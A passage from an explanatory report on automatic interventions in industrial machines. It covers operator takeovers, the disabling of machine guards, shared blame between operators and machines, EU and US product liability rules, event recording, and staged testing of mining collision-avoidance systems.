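Quality corrections that act all the time are much closer to the automation in Bainbridge's process plants. If tip-off assist finishes every load, the loader operator gets no practice at judging the last bucket, which is the hardest part of the job, and has to do it without help when the scale fails. Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a grader's cutting edge wears down and the system lowers the blade a little further each day. The surface stays accurate until the blade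 can go no lower, and the operator then takes over a machine in worse condition than any they have handled. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes and make their own failures obvious. For the grader, this could mean an alert as soon as the correction exceeds its normal range.

*Ironies of Automation* is a theoretical paper and does not measure how quickly skills fade. A quarry could measure this by having each operator fill one truck a day without tip-off assist and comparing the errors in weight over six months. If the errors grew, the increase would show how much skill the operators were losing. The daily practice might also slow the loss.

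### Taking over from the system

Operators can also resist a correction while it is happening. Researchers have studied this mainly with automated cars, by letting drivers take over during a manoeuvre the car has begun.

*Do you trust me?* (2023) describes a test-track experiment at Virginia Tech by a team that included Ford researchers. An experimenter in the back seat used a second set of controls to imitate a self-driving car. After about two hours on public roads, each participant rode round a test track behind another car at 45 mph (72 km/h). A cardboard box then came into view ahead, and the test car either braked or swerved at about 0.3 g.

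Only two of the 34 drivers with usable video took over, one in each type of manoeuvre, and both did it safely. Eleven reached for the wheel or the brake pedal. Most were looking at the road when the manoeuvre began, so they had probably seen what was happening and decided to leave it to the car. They also knew that someone in the back could take control in an emergency, which may have made them unusually calm. Because there were only 34 drivers, the true takeover rate could be from about 1% to 20%, at 95% confidence.

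More drivers in a simulator took over from an automated car when it braked harder and later. Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, ran two experiments with 100 people in total. They first gave each driver either a more reliable or a less reliable automated car, to raise or lower their trust in it. Drivers took over more often when they trusted the car less and when the gap to the vehicle ahead was shorter.

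Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022), in *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control*, studied how well people drive after taking over. In a simulator, 60 drivers experienced eight manoeuvres in which the car swerved round an obstacle and back. Partway through, a sound told them to take over. The drivers reacted very fast, but steered and braked more strongly than necessary.

The table compares these results with the Munich simulator experiment described earlier. The rates for Becker and colleagues come from *Do you trust me?*.

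| Experiment | What the car did | Drivers who took over | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do you trust me?* | Braked or swerved moderately for a box | 6% | Both drivers stayed safe |
| Becker and colleagues | Braked hard when another vehicle cut in | 15.7–25.5% | Some collisions |
| Munich simulator | Stopped in its lane or on the hard shoulder | About 64% | Four accidents |
| Roche and colleagues | Swerved round an obstacle and back | All, because a sound told them to | Higher risk of leaving the lane or colliding |

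The rates vary so much partly because the manoeuvres differed. Drivers mostly accepted a moderate swerve round a box, while many objected to stopping on a motorway when they could have overtaken. Simulators may also exaggerate the problem, since a bad decision in one can't hurt anyone. None of these rates applies directly to a loader, whose operator is already holding the controls when the brake engages.

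The effect of trust probably carries over. In the illustrative mine, an operator experiences about 100 false interventions for every dangerous error. After a few months, the operator could reasonably assume that the next intervention is false too, and press the accelerator or reach for the override. False interventions can therefore reduce protection even if nobody switches the system off.

Workload may also matter. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that people let a computer assign most tasks when there was little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. On a worksite, this would mean that operators cancel more corrections when the yard is crowded.

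### Correcting the correction

Mode confusion can also lead operators to work against the system by compensating for a change they don't know it has made. Suppose the operator of a crusher sets the feed to 100 tonnes an hour, and the system reduces it by 10% without telling the operator because the motor is overheating. The operator sees 90 tonnes an hour and raises the setting to 111, which brings the feed back to about 100, so the motor continues to overheat. If the system later ends its correction, the feed jumps to 111 tonnes an hour, 11 more than the operator wanted.

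The operator and the system have both acted reasonably given the information available to each. The operator needs to see the requested and actual feed side by side, with the reason for the difference. Bainbridge similarly argues that when people share work with a computer without knowing which tasks it is handling and how, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

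On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, after the first officer and the autopilot made opposing control inputs. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the first officer, who was flying, had accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode, while the first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. The autopilot countered by moving the horizontal stabiliser to raise the nose.

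In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. The harder the first officer pushed, the further the stabiliser moved the other way, almost to its limit. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When the captain took over and the engines went to high power, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Airbus had offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

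The autopilot was carrying out an accidental command and was not designed to catch the pilot's mistakes. But a correcting machine can produce the same conflict if it responds to the operator's resistance by correcting more strongly. A designer can prevent this by making the system treat sustained resistance as a sign that the operator disagrees, stop increasing its correction, and alert the operator. An emergency brake is an exception, because a panicked operator may be pressing the accelerator by mistake.

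### Switching the system off

The longest record of operators disabling safety equipment comes from factory machines with guards. A guard might be a door that stops the machine when it opens, or a light barrier that stops it when a hand crosses the beam. Most of these devices use no AI, but they interrupt work for safety much as an automatic brake does.

Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports that people had disabled guards on an estimated 27.2% of machines. They had done so temporarily, for a particular task, on 17.2% of machines and permanently on 10%. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%.

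These are the respondents' impressions, and nobody inspected the machines to confirm them. The insurers recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which probably attracted people already interested in the problem. Half the respondents knew of an accident or near miss caused by a disabled guard.

An older survey found a higher figure, but it counted guards, while the newer one counted machines. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (tampering with protective devices on machines), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed 940 people with knowledge of metalworking companies, who estimated that about 37% of guards were disabled at least some of the time. One machine can have several guards, so the two figures don't show whether the problem has become less common. In the newer survey, 57% of respondents believed that it had.

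Apfeld and colleagues also collected detailed questionnaires on 202 machines with disabled guards, which give better evidence of why people disable them. About a quarter of operators said disabling the guard let them work faster or produce more. Others wanted a better view of the work or a quicker way to clear faults. In about 9% of cases, operators could not do the job with the guard working. DGUV likewise found that people most often disable guards to clear faults, set up the machine or repair it.

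Bypassing a guard took about 12 minutes on average. If a guard delays the operator by 20 seconds 30 times a shift, it takes up 10 minutes a shift, so the operator would recover the time spent bypassing it in little more than one shift. An automatic brake that falsely stops a loader for two minutes once an hour would take up 16 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the operator can cover its camera with tape in seconds.

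How often people bypass a guard also depends on its type. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents reported that people disabled movable guards, such as doors, frequently or permanently. Only 15% reported this for light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats, which DGUV attributes to their getting in the way less. The older survey shows a similar pattern. Neither survey measured how much each guard reduced output, so they can't show how much bypassing an extra minute of delay would cause. Still, the reasons people gave and the differences between devices suggest that people bypass a guard more often the more it gets in their way. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) explains that operators come to regard a guard as harassment when it doesn't suit the way the machine has to be used.

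Temporary bypasses easily become permanent. On 69% of the machines that Apfeld and colleagues examined, people left the guard disabled when the machine returned to automatic operation, although most bypasses were quick to undo. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The researchers suggest that working for months without an accident makes people consider a bypass harmless. The next person to use the machine may not know that the guard is off.

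Operators sometimes switch off automation for reasons other than lost output. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Operators whose job has become watching a screen may want to keep their skills and status, or may be bored. Locking the switch does not by itself solve either problem.

### Which remedies work

Making the safe method quicker is probably the best way to reduce bypassing. Of 100 machines whose guards operators had disabled during automatic operation, 60 had no safe way to make the necessary manual adjustments, according to Apfeld and colleagues. A slow-speed mode for clearing faults would remove the main reason to disable the guard on many of them. It would not stop all bypassing, because the other 40 machines already had a safe method. On some of these, the guard blocked the view or slowed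 the work.

Managers' attitudes also seem to matter. In companies where superiors tolerated bypassing guards, DGUV found disabled guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. In the tolerant companies, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by a disabled guard, about twice the share elsewhere. Part of the difference may come from badly designed machines, which may lead a company to tolerate bypassing because the work would otherwise stop.

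Another promising remedy is an override that ends automatically. Herrmann proposes that when a user temporarily changes what an AI system does, the change should expire after a set time or event, and the user should clearly see that normal operation has resumed. On a loader, the operator could suspend automatic braking for one approach to a truck, after which it would resume. Operators would not have to remember to switch it back on, though an annoyed operator could still keep renewing the override. Herrmann offers this as a design principle and gives no measurements of its effect.

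Feedback has better experimental support. Schindler and colleagues cite three studies in which car drivers kept longer gaps when a display told them how closely they were following, though they know of no similar research with truck drivers. In the Munich research, recommending a response also made drivers much less likely to swerve left into traffic. Both kinds of feedback came while people were driving, but a supervisor could also go through the video of an emergency stop with the operator at the end of the shift, so the operator learns which interventions were right. Operators are unlikely to speak openly if they expect the recording to be used against them.

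Bainbridge suggests limiting skill loss by letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. Fifteen minutes in an eight-hour shift is about 3% of the working time. Manual practice suits quality corrections, where a mistake wastes a little material. Switching off an emergency brake for practice would endanger people on the site, so operators should practise responding to it in a closed area with a dummy.

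A site could also reserve quality corrections for busy periods. Bainbridge describes research in which people did better by hand on a single simple task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. A grader operator could therefore work by hand on easy stretches, where errors do little harm, and use the automatic blade on difficult ones. This would give the operator regular practice, but they would still need some supervised practice on difficult ground, where a failure of the automatic blade would be hardest to handle.

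## Who is responsible when operator and machine share control

A supervisor who reviews an emergency stop with the operator has to decide who was wrong. This is much harder after an injury, because the operator gave one command, the machine may have carried out another, and other people chose the thresholds, training and site layout months earlier.

According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and understood the situation well enough to see how to prevent it. Legal responsibility can go further, because a manufacturer may have to pay compensation even if it was not careless.

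### Four accidents with one loader

Suppose a quarry employs an operator to drive a loader with automatic braking. The manufacturer supplies the software, and a remote service provider monitors the cameras and adjusts the settings.

In one accident, the system overrides an operator who is right. Rocks start to fall from the quarry face and the operator shifts the loader into reverse, but the system blocks the gear because it has detected a traffic cone. A rock hits the cab and injures the operator. The operator understood the danger and could have done more only with an override switch and enough time to use it. The quarry could have kept the loader away from the unstable face. The manufacturer chose to block reverse for any object and decided whether to fit an override switch. The service provider could have noticed earlier false stops in the same place and told the quarry.

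The opposite failure is a missed intervention. For example, an operator reverses a loader without looking while mud covers the camera, and the loader hits a worker. Looking behind would have prevented this, so the operator bears a large share of the responsibility. But if the service provider had received a fault code from the camera two days earlier, it would have known that the protection was gone and could have phoned the quarry. If it did phone, and the quarry kept the loader working among people on foot, the quarry would be much more to blame than the provider. The manufacturer could also have limited the reversing speed whenever the camera was blocked.

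An operator can also cancel a correct intervention. Suppose the loader stops for a worker the operator can't see, and the operator presses the override, reverses and hits the worker. Even an operator used to false stops is wrong to reverse without checking the monitor, because checking takes about two seconds and someone could die. The quarry and the service provider could have seen in the records that operators were cancelling nearly every stop. The manufacturer could have measured how often its system stops needlessly and made the override work only after the screen had shown the rear view for a moment.

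Finally, the operator and the system can both make a mistake within a few seconds. The loader correctly stops for a worker, who then crouches to pick up a tool. The detector no longer picks up the worker, so the system releases the brake. The operator assumes the way is clear and reverses without looking. The manufacturer knew the detector can miss crouching people and could have required the operator to confirm that the area was clear. The quarry could have taught operators that a released brake doesn't mean the way is clear. If the service provider had recently shortened the wait before release to save time, it also contributed.

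Shares of responsibility for an accident don't have to add up to 100%. If a loader injures a worker, and the worker would have been unhurt if the operator had looked or if the brake had stayed on, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can escape responsibility by blaming the other. The quarry usually has some responsibility too, because it decides who works near the loader.

### Whom people blame

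Most experiments on blame use stories about cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people in the United States to read short accounts of a car killing a pedestrian. In the main versions, either a person drove while a machine monitored them and could override them, as on a loader with automatic braking, or the machine drove while the person monitored it and could override it.

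Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The first study had 786 participants and the second had 779. The table shows the average ratings for cases where the machine could override the person. Just under 200 people in each study judged these cases.

| What happened | Study | Person | Machine or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
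| The person drove safely, and the machine swerved into the pedestrian | First | 19 | 84 |
| | Second | 24 | 78 |
| The person drove at the pedestrian, and the machine did not intervene | First | 78 | 53 |
| | Second | 73 | 49 |

When only the machine made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the machine. When both made mistakes, participants in both studies blamed the person about 24 points more than the machine. In the first study, that gap is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, judging by the published confidence intervals, which is a fairly large effect. The gap was smaller when the machine drove and the person could override it, at 16 points in the first study and 11 in the second.

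Having a machine to share the blame hardly changed the person's rating. In the second study, the rating was 76 for a driver alone in an ordinary car and 73 for a driver with a machine that could have intervened. The machine's rating fell much more, from 76 in a fully autonomous car to 49 when it shared control with a person. Participants considered the person and the machine about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

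A third study, with 973 participants, used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Participants rated the person and the machine similarly even when both made the worse choice (39 and 37 when the machine could override). The extra blame for the person may therefore depend on whether one action is obviously right.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries would blame manufacturers too little when both driver and machine make mistakes. That is plausible, but the participants in their study read a few sentences in which the mistakes were already clear, whereas a jury hears expert evidence on whether there was a mistake at all.

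Other experiments give mixed results. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military. In the first two, breaking a norm increased blame by a similar amount for people and machines. In these stories, though, the person and the machine acted independently, and neither supervised the other. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people judged crashes with a single driver and blamed machines more than humans for their mistakes.

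There is less evidence from industry. Researchers at North Carolina State University showed 164 people workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. The university reports that participants usually blamed the human when the human was operating the robot. According to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, they blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed the human. In *Adaptivity and Revealed Robot Aversion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gorny and Schäfer, 2025), people worked with a real industrial robot in a realistic production setting. Participants attributed more responsibility for the result to robots than to human coworkers, although overall productivity was the same.

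The machine could not override its operator in either industrial experiment, so neither replicates the car studies. A researcher could cheaply test whether the car findings hold for industrial machines by rewriting the car studies' stories for a loader and showing them to safety managers and accident investigators, whose judgements affect operators more directly than the public's.

### Operators as crumple zones

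In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people often blame the nearest operator for failures the operator could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It involved operators who cancelled a correct intervention:

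1. A blockage stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor system, and the reactor shut down automatically.
2. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained out.
3. Backup pumps started automatically.
4. The operators thought that there was too much water and shut the pumps off.

In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, operators shut off cooling pumps and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Their mistake was understandable given what they could see. The control room did not show the water level directly, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Two days earlier, someone had left valves closed after a test, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except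 for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits Elish's argument, since the person with the least influence over the system's design faced the criminal case. However, the driver's job was to watch the road, and the driver could have done so.

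One reply to Elish is that a person who still has real power to act has some duty to use it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a related argument about autonomous weapons, that a commander who chooses to activate one keeps control in the relevant sense and can foresee that it may make errors. On an industrial site, this argument applies more to the company that chose the machine than to the operator, who may lose their job for refusing to start it. It also makes responsibility too easy to assign, because someone can know that a brake may sometimes fail without knowing that it will fail on a particular day.

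Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and does not claim that operators are blameless. The disagreement is mainly about how much control an operator really has. If a system wrongly steers a loader moving at 3 m/s towards a wall 2 metres away, the loader hits the wall in 0.7 seconds, less than half the 1.5 seconds the operator needs to react. An override switch would not help, and it would be unfair to blame the operator for not using it. If the wall were 30 metres away, the operator would have 10 seconds to react and use the switch, and would bear some responsibility for failing to do so.

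The experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that people's sense of responsibility depends on having a choice. The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software ruled out unsafe actions and left each person with six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly.

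In this experiment, the restrictions measurably improved decisions only when they left the person a single action, and therefore no choice. The participants were not experts and nobody could get hurt, so a real operator might feel more responsible. People can also feel responsible for a decision they don't control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could add a meaningless choice to keep people feeling responsible. An override that the operator never has time to use would be an example.

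### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

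Software now counts as a product, so the maker of a braking program can be liable alongside the maker of the loader. A mine that develops software for its own trucks also counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that puts a machine into service after substantially modifying it without the manufacturer's approval, for example by adding an automatic brake that creates a new hazard.

A remote provider of a digital service can also be liable if the manufacturer approved the service and the machine needs it for one of its functions. A provider that sends a braking system a wrong map of the site could fall under this rule. Someone who gives an operator bad advice by telephone probably would not, so the injured person would have to show carelessness under national law.

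A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. This counts against an automatic brake that fails to detect a worker, but one failure may not prove that the brake is defective. The manufacturer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a camera to find every person in fog, especially if the manual warns about fog.

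Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has this control if it can still send updates. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the previous one defective, so manufacturers can improve a detector without admitting that the old one was unsafe.

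The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

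If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This could matter a lot for learned detectors, since even their developers may not be able to explain why one missed a particular person. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The effect of an operator's mistake on the manufacturer's liability depends on who is hurt. Suppose a defective brake and a careless operator contribute equally to an accident that causes €100,000 of harm. If the victim is a worker on foot, the manufacturer is liable for the full amount, though it may be able to recover part of it from others. If the victim is the operator, the court may reduce the compensation, perhaps to €50,000. The public may blame the operator in both accidents, but the worker can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

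The directive does not cover most losses from quality corrections, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. A factory that loses a batch to a wrong correction would normally have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

### How many countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's August survey, found the following.

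| Progress in August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps only | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 |

Another law firm, Covington (2025), listed the same three adopters in an update on 17 August. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number may be higher now. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (new product liability; Januschewsky, 2026), Austria was still late on 4 December, when its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

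In a country that misses the deadline, an injured worker generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. National laws will also differ on some points. Germany's draft protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but Finland's does not, so a manufacturer there could be liable for a detector failure that nobody could have found.

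The directive does not make it easier to prove that an employer or a remote adviser was careless. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with those claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules.

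### The United States

US employees who are hurt at work usually receive workers' compensation without having to prove fault, but in exchange they generally can't sue their employer. They can still sue the machine's manufacturer. Product liability is mostly state law, and when a design is alleged to be faulty, many courts consider whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. For a loader that releases its brake too early, the alternative might be a longer delay before release. Courts have not settled whether software by itself is a product.

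In some states, the manufacturer can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the employer, which may reduce the compensation the manufacturer has to pay. The EU directive does not allow this reduction for a third party's mistake.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. European employers have a broadly similar duty. In both places, a record of 50 near misses at the same corner would make it hard for a company to argue that it did not know about the danger.

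### What an event record must hold

Accident records often give too little detail to establish who did what. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a search for "robot" in US workplace accident records going back to 1984 returned 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. In most of the accidents, the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect. Such a movement could result from a software fault, a colleague's command or the robot following its program correctly.

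A useful record contains the command the operator gave, the command the machine carried out, the state of the sensors, the software version and the time. The table shows an invented record of the accident with the crouching worker.

| Time | Operator's command | What the loader did | Detector output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Reverse at 2 m/s | Reversed at 2 m/s | Person at 5 m |
| 0.5 s | Reverse at 2 m/s | Started to brake | Person at 4 m |
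| 1.5 s | Neutral | Stopped, brake on | Person at 3 m |
| 4.0 s | Neutral | Brake on | Nobody |
| 6.0 s | Neutral | Released the brake | Nobody |
| 8.0 s | Reverse at 1 m/s | Reversed at 1 m/s | Nobody |
| 11.0 s | Reverse at 1 m/s | Hit the worker | Nobody |

The columns other than the loader's movement show that the system released the brake by itself and that the operator then gave a new command. Without them, the record would show only that the loader stopped, started again and hit someone, which would look exactly like an operator cancelling a correct stop. The software version and settings would show whether the two-second wait before release was a factory setting or a later change. The investigator would still need the camera images, because the entry "nobody" could mean that the worker had left or that the detector had missed them.

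The record also has to cover enough time. The Volvo and Renault trucks described earlier save the three seconds before and after each automatic braking. Here, that recording would end at 3.5 seconds, just before the detector stopped detecting the worker. A missed intervention would not trigger a recording, so the machine has to record continuously and save the last minute or so whenever there is an impact or the operator presses a button.

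If the clocks in the computers that record the pedal and the automatic brake differ by half a second, the record may show that the operator braked first when the system did. The manufacturer usually writes the software that creates the record, although it may later be the defendant. It could reduce suspicion of tampering by giving an independent body a digital fingerprint of each file, so that any later change could be detected. The EU's Machinery Regulation also imposes recording duties.

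### Who controls the record and how employers use it

The quarry has a claim to the record because it owns the loader, the manufacturer because it may store the data, and the operator because the record describes their actions. In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's crash recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee, but the law does not cover loaders. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives a company that owns or rents a connected machine a right to the data it generates, but does not give that right to an employee who drives the machine.

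European data protection law gives operators some access to the records, because a record linked to an identifiable operator is personal data. But an injured worker on foot may not be able to get the technical data under that law. The disclosure rule in the Product Liability Directive applies to the defendant, usually the manufacturer. If only the employer has the record, the worker may depend on other national rules to get it. A contract that required the manufacturer and the employer each to keep a sealed copy would reduce this problem.

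Employers also want to use these records for coaching and discipline. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before the employer introduces equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Even where the law allows it, ranking operators by their number of interventions is unfair. If 50 equally careful operators average 20 false interventions a year each, chance alone would put the highest count at about 30 and the lowest at about 11. A manager who relied on the ranking might discipline one operator and praise another who was no more careful.

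Individual events are a fairer basis for coaching than yearly totals. For discipline, quarries could adapt a rule from aviation. US airlines can run approved programmes that analyse routine flight data, and the Federal Aviation Administration does not use these data to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Under a similar rule, a quarry could discipline an operator who tapes over a camera, but train one who looks over their shoulder too late.

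The employer can't protect its operators by ignoring the records. If they show an operator repeatedly overriding the brake without looking, the employer has to act before that operator hurts somebody. It may need to retrain the operator or move them to other work, and it should find out whether the brake has been stopping the loader for no reason.

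## Testing before release

A quarry can learn from its event records that a brake keeps stopping loaders for no reason, but only after the brake is in use. Manufacturers and mines can find many such faults before release by testing in stages, starting where mistakes do little damage and nobody can get hurt.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the software on recordings of past work | Finding false interventions cheaply | The recorded machine doesn't respond |
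| Simulation | Run the software in a computer model of the site | Trying dangerous situations | The model may leave out what matters |
| Test bench | Connect the real controller to artificial signals | Checking timing and faults | No real brakes, load or ground |
| Proving ground | Drive real vehicles towards dummies and each other | Checking everything from detection to stopping | Few runs in tidy conditions |
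| Shadow mode | Run the system on working machines, recording its interventions without carrying them out | Measuring false interventions in real work | Operators never feel a correction |
| Limited release | Let the system intervene on a few machines | Seeing how operators and production respond | Very few dangerous errors occur |

Engineers often return to an earlier stage of testing. For example, they may turn a fault that first appears on the proving ground into a recording they can replay after every change to the software.

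### Replaying recorded work

In a replay, engineers note each moment when the software would have intervened, as Hook and colleagues did with the Cessna flights. A computer can replay months of work in one night.

The result depends heavily on where the recordings come from. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, replayed road traffic that drones had filmed. Their deliberately simple emergency-braking program predicted paths up to five seconds ahead, braked moderately when a collision was less than 1.6 seconds away and braked fully at 0.6 seconds. The table covers the 250 activations where the recording ran long enough for someone to judge them.

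| Where the cars were | Distance driven | Activations | Distance per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 | – |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 14 | 1,484 km |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 | 17 km |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 | 3.6 km |
| University campus | 124 km | 1 | 124 km |

A supplier who replayed only the motorway recordings could truthfully report no false interventions in nearly 36,000 km. A mine should therefore ask for recordings from its loading areas as well as its haul roads.

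Replay can't show what happens after an intervention, because the truck in the recording carries on as before. Engineers can't tell whether it would have stopped in time or whether the truck behind would have hit it. They also can't test a new radar on recordings from an old one.

### Simulating what is too dangerous to stage

In a simulation, the modelled machine does respond, and nobody gets hurt if it responds badly. *An Overview of Methods and Parameters to Evaluate Detection Performance* (Bickson, Homer and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, reviews methods for testing collision systems on haul trucks. It describes an Australian coal-industry project that identified six accident-prone scenarios and concluded that physically testing all of them would be unsafe. The project's researchers recommended computer models for tests at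 intersections and near drops, which were among the riskiest.

Simulation is also better for testing combinations of conditions. Seven conditions with two values each, such as dust or no dust, make 128 combinations. For physical tests, the Australian researchers planned to use a statistical design that needs only eight runs. Eight runs can show roughly how much each condition matters on its own, but testers can easily miss that a system that works in dust and on slopes fails on a dusty slope. A simulator can run all 128 combinations overnight, but the results are only useful if its model of dust is right.

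Simulation cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out. If the modelled camera never gets dirty, a million simulated hours will contain no failures caused by mud. Engineers can check a simulator by reproducing proving-ground runs in it and comparing the simulated detection ranges and stopping distances with the measured ones. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems for road vehicles has one annex on physical tests and another on assessing the credibility of simulation tools.

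### What South African law requires

South Africa has an unusually well-documented scheme for the physical stages, partly because its law created a need for one. The Department of Mineral Resources' *Regulations Relating to Machinery and Equipment* (2015) apply these requirements at mines with a significant risk of collision:

1. The machine automatically detects a nearby pedestrian or another machine.
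2. It warns both the operator and the pedestrian, or both operators.
3. If nobody acts to prevent the collision, it slows to a safe speed.
4. It then brakes automatically.

Diesel machines underground and most electric machines must brake automatically for pedestrians. Diesel machines in open pits must do so for other diesel machines. These clauses don't require a diesel truck in an open pit to brake automatically for pedestrians, but the employer must still take reasonably practicable measures to protect them.

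On diesel machines, the braking system must also "fail to safe". The regulations define this as performing its intended function without harm to people and without human intervention. They don't define a safe speed or set a detection rate, stopping distance or limit on false interventions, so somebody else had to turn the duty into a test that a supplier could pass or fail.

The minister held back the automatic braking clauses for diesel machines when the other rules came into force. The clauses took effect on 21 December 2022, the day the government published the notice, with no transition period, according to Mondaq's *Mine Health and Safety Regulations* (2023). Engineering News' *TMM anti-collision system regulations may have implications for mining equipment OEMs* points out that the duty falls on the employer, who depends on manufacturers to supply the equipment. Enforcement has been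 uneven. Several mines had to close at the end of 2024 because they lacked collision avoidance systems, according to a quarrying association's account in Modern Quarrying (2025). The mines had argued, based on their own risk assessments, that traffic management was enough, with level 7 equipment at some sites.

### From the bench to the proving ground

The University of Pretoria's Vehicle Dynamics Group, whose research on steering and prediction appeared earlier, also runs the tests. It developed them with the mining industry and based them on guidelines from the Minerals Council South Africa.

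TORSA (2026), a supplier that went through the process, describes a first phase on a simulator. It checks the system against ISO/TS 21815-2, the standard for messages between a collision system and the machine it controls. Even a deviation in response time can count against the supplier. A bench suits these checks because engineers can repeat them exactly. They can also unplug a radar, freeze a camera image or cut the power hundreds of times and see whether the controller commands a safe state. But the bench can't show whether a loaded truck on a wet slope will reach that state.

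The next tests use light vehicles instead of mining trucks. Engineers install the collision system as they would on a mine, and a robot presses the brake pedal in response to its commands. The robot can control the stopping distance to represent a machine that only just meets the minimum brake specification (University of Pretoria, 2020). Precise satellite positioning records each vehicle's position and speed. This setup makes the tests repeatable, leaves room for error and doesn't take a truck out of production.

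A light vehicle also differs from a mining machine in ways that affect the sensors. *Evaluation of a Collision Avoidance System at an Underground Mine* (2023) reports tests of a radio-tag system on loaders at a South African platinum mine. In the surface trials, metal parts of the loader stood between the system and tags in front of the bucket, and the system failed to detect those tags. A pickup has no bucket, so a test on one could not have revealed this fault. The system also worked better underground than on the surface, so the surface trials alone would have understated its underground performance.

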